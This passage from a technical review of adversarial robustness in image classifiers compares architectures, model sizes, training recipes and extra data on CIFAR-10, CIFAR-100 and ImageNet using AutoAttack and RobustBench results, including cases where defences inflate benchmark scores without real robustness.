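*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* compares three such networks with a WRN-28-10 at about 5 billion FLOPs, all trained with the same basic TRADES recipe.

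| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 million | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| RACL | 32.5 million | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 million | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 54.42% | 26.75% |

Automated search has so far contributed little to the leaderboard. Of the searched architectures, only AdvRush clearly beat the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, by 1.2 points, and it had no advantage on CIFAR-100. RobustResNet-A1, designed by hand through controlled experiments, beat AdvRush by 1.5 points. Cell search keeps the depth, width and activation that the designers chose, which may explain the small gains. NERO-Net, a 2026 evolutionary search, trained its candidates without adversarial examples, and the resulting network scored about ten points below a WRN-28-10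 after adversarial training.

### Smaller gains under stronger recipes

Changing the architecture helps less when the training recipe is better. The table includes results from the basic 100-epoch TRADES recipe and from a stronger one that trains for 400 epochs with weight averaging and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. None of these networks used extra data. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the Wide ResNets with the stronger recipe in 2021, and the RobustResNet code uses their recipe.

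| Network | FLOPs | Basic recipe | Stronger recipe | Gain from the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 5.2 billion | 51.66% | 57.50% | +5.8 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 5.1 billion | 54.42% | 59.39% | +5.0 |
| WRN-70-16 | 38.8 billion | 52.80% | 60.07% | +7.3 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 39.4 billion | 56.29% | 61.10% | +4.8 |

The stronger training recipe raised every network's AutoAttack accuracy by 4.8 to 7.3 points. The redesigned architecture added 2.8 points to the small network under the basic recipe and 1.9 under the stronger one. For the large network, the gain fell from 3.5 points to 1.0. The architecture thus accounts for 42% of the total improvement from WRN-70-16 with the basic recipe to RobustResNet-A4 with the stronger one if the architecture is changed first, and 12% if the recipe is changed first.

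The gain is smaller still with extra data. With 500,000 additional images, RobustResNet-A1 reached 63.70% robust accuracy, 0.9 points above the 62.80% of Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10. At the largest size, RobustBench lists WideResNet-A4, from the same project as RobustResNet-A1, at 65.79%, Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 at 65.88%, and a later WRN-70-16 by Rebuffi and colleagues at 66.58%. All three models used extra images and about the same compute, so the new proportions brought no gain in robust accuracy at this size.

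The new architecture still saves compute, which a ranking by robust accuracy doesn't show. Under the stronger recipe without extra data, RobustResNet-A2 matched WRN-70-16 (60.00% against 60.07%) with 39 million parameters instead of 267 million and about a quarter of the FLOPs.

### Matched entries on the leaderboard

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list of 2 April 2026 ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 first, at 73.71%. Their WRN-82-8 is at 71.59%, a modified Wide ResNet called RaWideResNet-70-16 at 71.07%, and an ordinary WRN-70-16 at 70.69%. The newest entries date from 2024. Nearly all of the top 20 are Wide ResNets or small modifications of them, so the list contains few direct comparisons of architectures.

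The best such comparison is between the two 70-16 networks, both trained with 50 million synthetic images. Peng and colleagues changed the proportions, first layer and channel weighting of their network, the RaWideResNet. It leads by 0.38 points, or 38 of the 10,000 test images. Two runs of the same WRN-28-10 recipe typically differ by about 0.33 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Peng and colleagues had gained far more from similar changes on ImageNet.

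Other pairs differ in only one factor, or nearly so. In the table, the pairs that change size, augmentation or data each come from a single paper, so the rest of the recipe probably stayed the same. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's list of 3 April 2026.

| What differs | Dataset and additional images | Pair | AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| architecture | CIFAR-10, 50 million synthetic | WRN-70-16 → RaWideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% → 71.07% | +0.4 |
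| size | CIFAR-10, none | WRN-34-10 → WRN-34-20 | 56.94% → 57.71% | +0.8 |
| size | CIFAR-10, none | WRN-34-10 → WRN-70-16 | 56.26% → 57.61% | +1.4 |
| size | CIFAR-10, 1 million synthetic | WRN-28-10 → WRN-70-16 | 60.75% → 64.25% | +3.5 |
| size | CIFAR-10, 100 million synthetic | WRN-28-10 → WRN-70-16 | 63.44% → 66.11% | +2.7 |
| size | CIFAR-100, 50 million synthetic | WRN-28-10 → WRN-70-16 | 38.83% → 42.67% | +3.8 |
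| loss | CIFAR-10, 20 million synthetic | WRN-28-10, TRADES → DKL | 67.31% → 67.73% | +0.4 |
| loss | CIFAR-100, 50 million synthetic | WRN-28-10, TRADES → DKL | 38.83% → 39.18% | +0.4 |
| augmentation | CIFAR-100, none | WRN-34-10, without → with AutoAugment | 31.91% → 32.52% | +0.6 |
| data | CIFAR-10, none → real images | WRN-70-16 | 57.20% → 65.88% | +8.7 |
| data | CIFAR-100, none → real images | WRN-70-16 | 30.03% → 36.88% | +6.9 |

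Extra data gives by far the largest gains. Model size comes next, with a sevenfold increase in parameters adding about three points when training uses extra images. A new loss or a redesigned block adds about half a point at the top of the leaderboard.

Filtering the leaderboard for models without extra data does not remove the effect of additional images, because the "extra data" column covers only real images from outside the dataset. A network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images therefore appears beside one trained on CIFAR-10's original 50,000.

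### Architecture changes that fool AutoAttack

Some changes to a network raise its AutoAttack accuracy without making it more robust. MeanSparse is an operator added to a trained network to remove small variations of the features around their mean, which an attacker would exploit. RobustBench lists two CIFAR-10 networks and one CIFAR-100 network with the operator. The table compares each with the same network without it. "Best known" is the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced.

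| Network | Before, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appears to gain 1.0 to 2.1 points under AutoAttack. But under stronger attacks, which replace its unhelpful gradient with an approximation, each modified network does worse than the original. Without these attacks, MeanSparse would have held first place on both leaderboards and looked like the largest recent gain from architecture.

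The k-winners-take-all activation produced an earlier case of the same kind. It keeps only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps whenever there is a change in the set of units it keeps. A DenseNet-121 with this activation has 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Square Attack with 30 restarts, together with one run of PGD, reduced this to 7.40%. An activation that raises AutoAttack accuracy therefore needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

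### From 44% to 74%

The oldest model of the standard type on the CIFAR-10 list, Mądry and colleagues' WRN-34-10, has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The current record is 29.7 points higher. The following path from that model to the record keeps the network nearly the same size for as long as possible.

| Step | AutoAttack | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' WRN-34-10 | 44.04% | | |
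| best WRN-34-10 without additional images | 58.04% | +14.0 | 47% |
| best WRN-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images | 67.73% | +9.7 | 33% |
| WRN-94-16 with several hundred million synthetic images | 73.71% | +6.0 | 20% |

The last step uses both a larger network and more images, so size accounts for at most 20% of the progress along this path. If size adds about three points, as in the matched CIFAR-10 pairs with additional images, its share is closer to 10%.

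Enlarging the network before improving anything else gives a lower figure. Under the basic TRADES recipe, the step from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 gained 1.1 points. With standard adversarial training and early stopping, Gowal and colleagues gained 2.4 points from a similar increase in parameters. These gains are 4% to 8% of the total. The switch from ReLU to SiLU, which is part of the recipe steps, adds perhaps 0.6 to 1.1 points, or 2% to 4%.

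New loss functions account for less of the recipe's 14-point gain than one might expect from the number of papers about them. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with the same standard loss as Mądry and colleagues and reached 51.18% under their own combined suite of attacks, which agrees closely with AutoAttack. About half of the 14 points therefore came from early stopping and better settings, without a new loss. In the comparison of three losses above, replacing the standard loss with TRADES or MART changed accuracy under the C&W attack by between −1.6 and +2.2 points, excluding the doubtful figure for WRN-70-16. The remaining gains came from techniques such as weight averaging, weight perturbation and data augmentation.

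Progress on a single architecture gives a similar impression. WRN-70-16 reached 57.20% in 2020 without additional images, then 60.07% with better augmentation, 66.11% with 100 million synthetic images and, in 2023, 70.69% with 50 million better synthetic images. The total gain was 13.5 points, with no change in the network's size.

### Transformers on CIFAR-10

For years, vision transformers were less robust than Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. The most robust one on RobustBench, XCiT-L12 from 2022, has 57.58% robust accuracy with extra data, five points below the WRN-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues had trained with extra data two years earlier. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% for a transformer. That is higher than any entry in the April 2026 RobustBench list, which does not include their model.

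They reached 74.97% in three steps, using the same 50 million synthetic images and mostly the same recipe as the WRN-70-16 that set the record of 70.69%.

| Network | Training epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (earlier record) | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% | |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% | +0.6 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% | +0.9 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% | +2.8 |

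Changing the architecture gave 0.6 of the 4.3 points, and the larger transformer gave another 0.9. The remaining 2.8 points, about two thirds of the total, came from training five times as long. The smaller transformer also gained 1.2 points when trained longer, for 6,000 epochs. The paper includes no Wide ResNet trained for 10,000 epochs, so the 3.9-point lead over the best earlier Wide ResNet, the abstract's main result, is weak evidence about how the two architectures compare.

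The comparison at 2,000 epochs is closer to a fair test, but small differences in the recipe could account for the transformer's 0.6-point lead. Wu, Song and colleagues tried five values of the TRADES weight β for the transformer and chose 3. With β = 5, the best value for Wide ResNets, the transformer reached 70.98%, 0.3 points ahead of the WRN-70-16. They also used stronger label smoothing, which makes the target labels slightly less certain. Without it, and with β = 5, the transformer reached 70.52%, slightly below the Wide ResNet. They trained on every CIFAR-10 training image and describe no separate validation set, so they probably chose these settings by test accuracy.

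The optimiser might have explained the result, since Wide ResNets usually train with stochastic gradient descent and the transformers used Lion, which applies only the sign of its update. Switching a WRN-28-10 to Lion changed its AutoAttack accuracy from 67.31% to 67.42%, which is within the noise. Switching the ViT-B/2 to stochastic gradient descent left it with only 75.06% clean accuracy and no AutoAttack result. The transformer's performance therefore depends partly on the optimiser and can't be credited to the architecture alone.

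Synthetic images matter even more to the transformer. After 1,000 epochs, a ViT-B/2 had 56.9% accuracy under PGD-40 when trained only on CIFAR-10 images and 73.8% when 90% of its training images were synthetic. The 17-point gap probably overstates the contribution of data alone, because training for 1,000 epochs on 50,000 images without early stopping makes severe overfitting likely. The gap still explains why transformers fell behind before good synthetic images existed.

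The ViT-B/2 needs 21.9 billion FLOPs per image, compared with 38.8 billion for the WRN-70-16, and has about a third of the parameters. The evidence that it matches the WRN-70-16's robustness with a little over half the compute is stronger than the evidence for its 0.6-point lead.

### ImageNet

The most robust ImageNet models are no longer ResNets. Wang and colleagues credit recent progress on ImageNet to larger models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, and progress on CIFAR-10 to the 50 million added images. The change of architecture also coincided with large gains among models of similar size. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* reports 50.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 4/255 for a ConvNeXt-T with 28.6 million parameters, while the best ReLU ResNet-50 on RobustBench, with about 25 million, reaches 34.96%.

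The activation function can't explain this 15-point gap, because ConvNeXt uses GELU and so did Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50, which reached only 35.51%. Much of the gap may come from training. The three ReLU ResNet-50s on RobustBench differ by 8.7 points although they share an architecture. The ConvNeXt recipe also includes stronger augmentation and, at least for the larger versions, starts from pretrained weights. No one has trained a ResNet-50 the same way, so 15 points is an upper limit on how much the network's design contributes.

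Gains are easier to credit to architecture when only a small part of the design changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* replaces the patchified first layer of ConvNeXts and vision transformers with a short stack of overlapping convolutions. It finds that this change, together with the training scheme, significantly affects robustness in both kinds of network.

This seems to contradict Croce and Hein's earlier finding that cutting the image into squares made a GELU ResNet-50 about four points more robust, but the two results start from different networks. A ResNet-50 begins with a single large convolution and a pooling step, which discard detail quickly, whereas the new stack reduces the resolution in several small steps. Overlap in the first layer is therefore probably not the only thing that matters, and a first layer that works well in one network may not suit another.

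RobArch is a 2023 family of ImageNet networks in three sizes. Its designers started from a ResNet, tested components one by one at a fixed number of parameters, and combined the ones that helped, so it is a useful measure of how far one can improve that design. The ConvNeXts and transformers with the convolutional first layer are more robust than the RobArch networks over a range of parameter counts and FLOPs. The training schemes again differ, so this comparison does not show that the convolutional first layer or the ConvNeXt block alone is better than RobArch's components.

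From the best ReLU ResNet-50 to the highest figure for a vision transformer, AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet has risen by 36 points.

| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | about 25 million | 34.96% | |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional first layer | 28.6 million | 50.2% | +15.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional first layer | 198 million | 57.7% | +7.5 |
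| ViT-g with 1.3 billion web images | about 1 billion | 71.0% | +13.3 |

The 7.5-point gap between the two ConvNeXts comes mostly from size, though their training schedules may differ. This gap is 21% of the total, probably about twice the share that size has on CIFAR-10. ViT-g's 13.3-point gain combines the effects of web images, five times as many parameters and a different architecture. Wang and colleagues' own ViT-L gained 7.5 points under PGD-20 from web images and longer training, so at least half of ViT-g's gain probably comes from data and training.

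Architecture's share is so uncertain because it depends on what produced the 15.2 points at the start. If the network's design produced all of them, architecture and size together would account for more than 60% of the rise on ImageNet. If the recipe and pretraining produced most of them, the figure would be nearer 30%.

ImageNet rankings at a single limit also don't measure one benefit of the new convolutional first layer. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* trained its networks only against ℓ∞ attacks, but this layer improved their robustness to ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks even more than their robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks limit the total size of the change.
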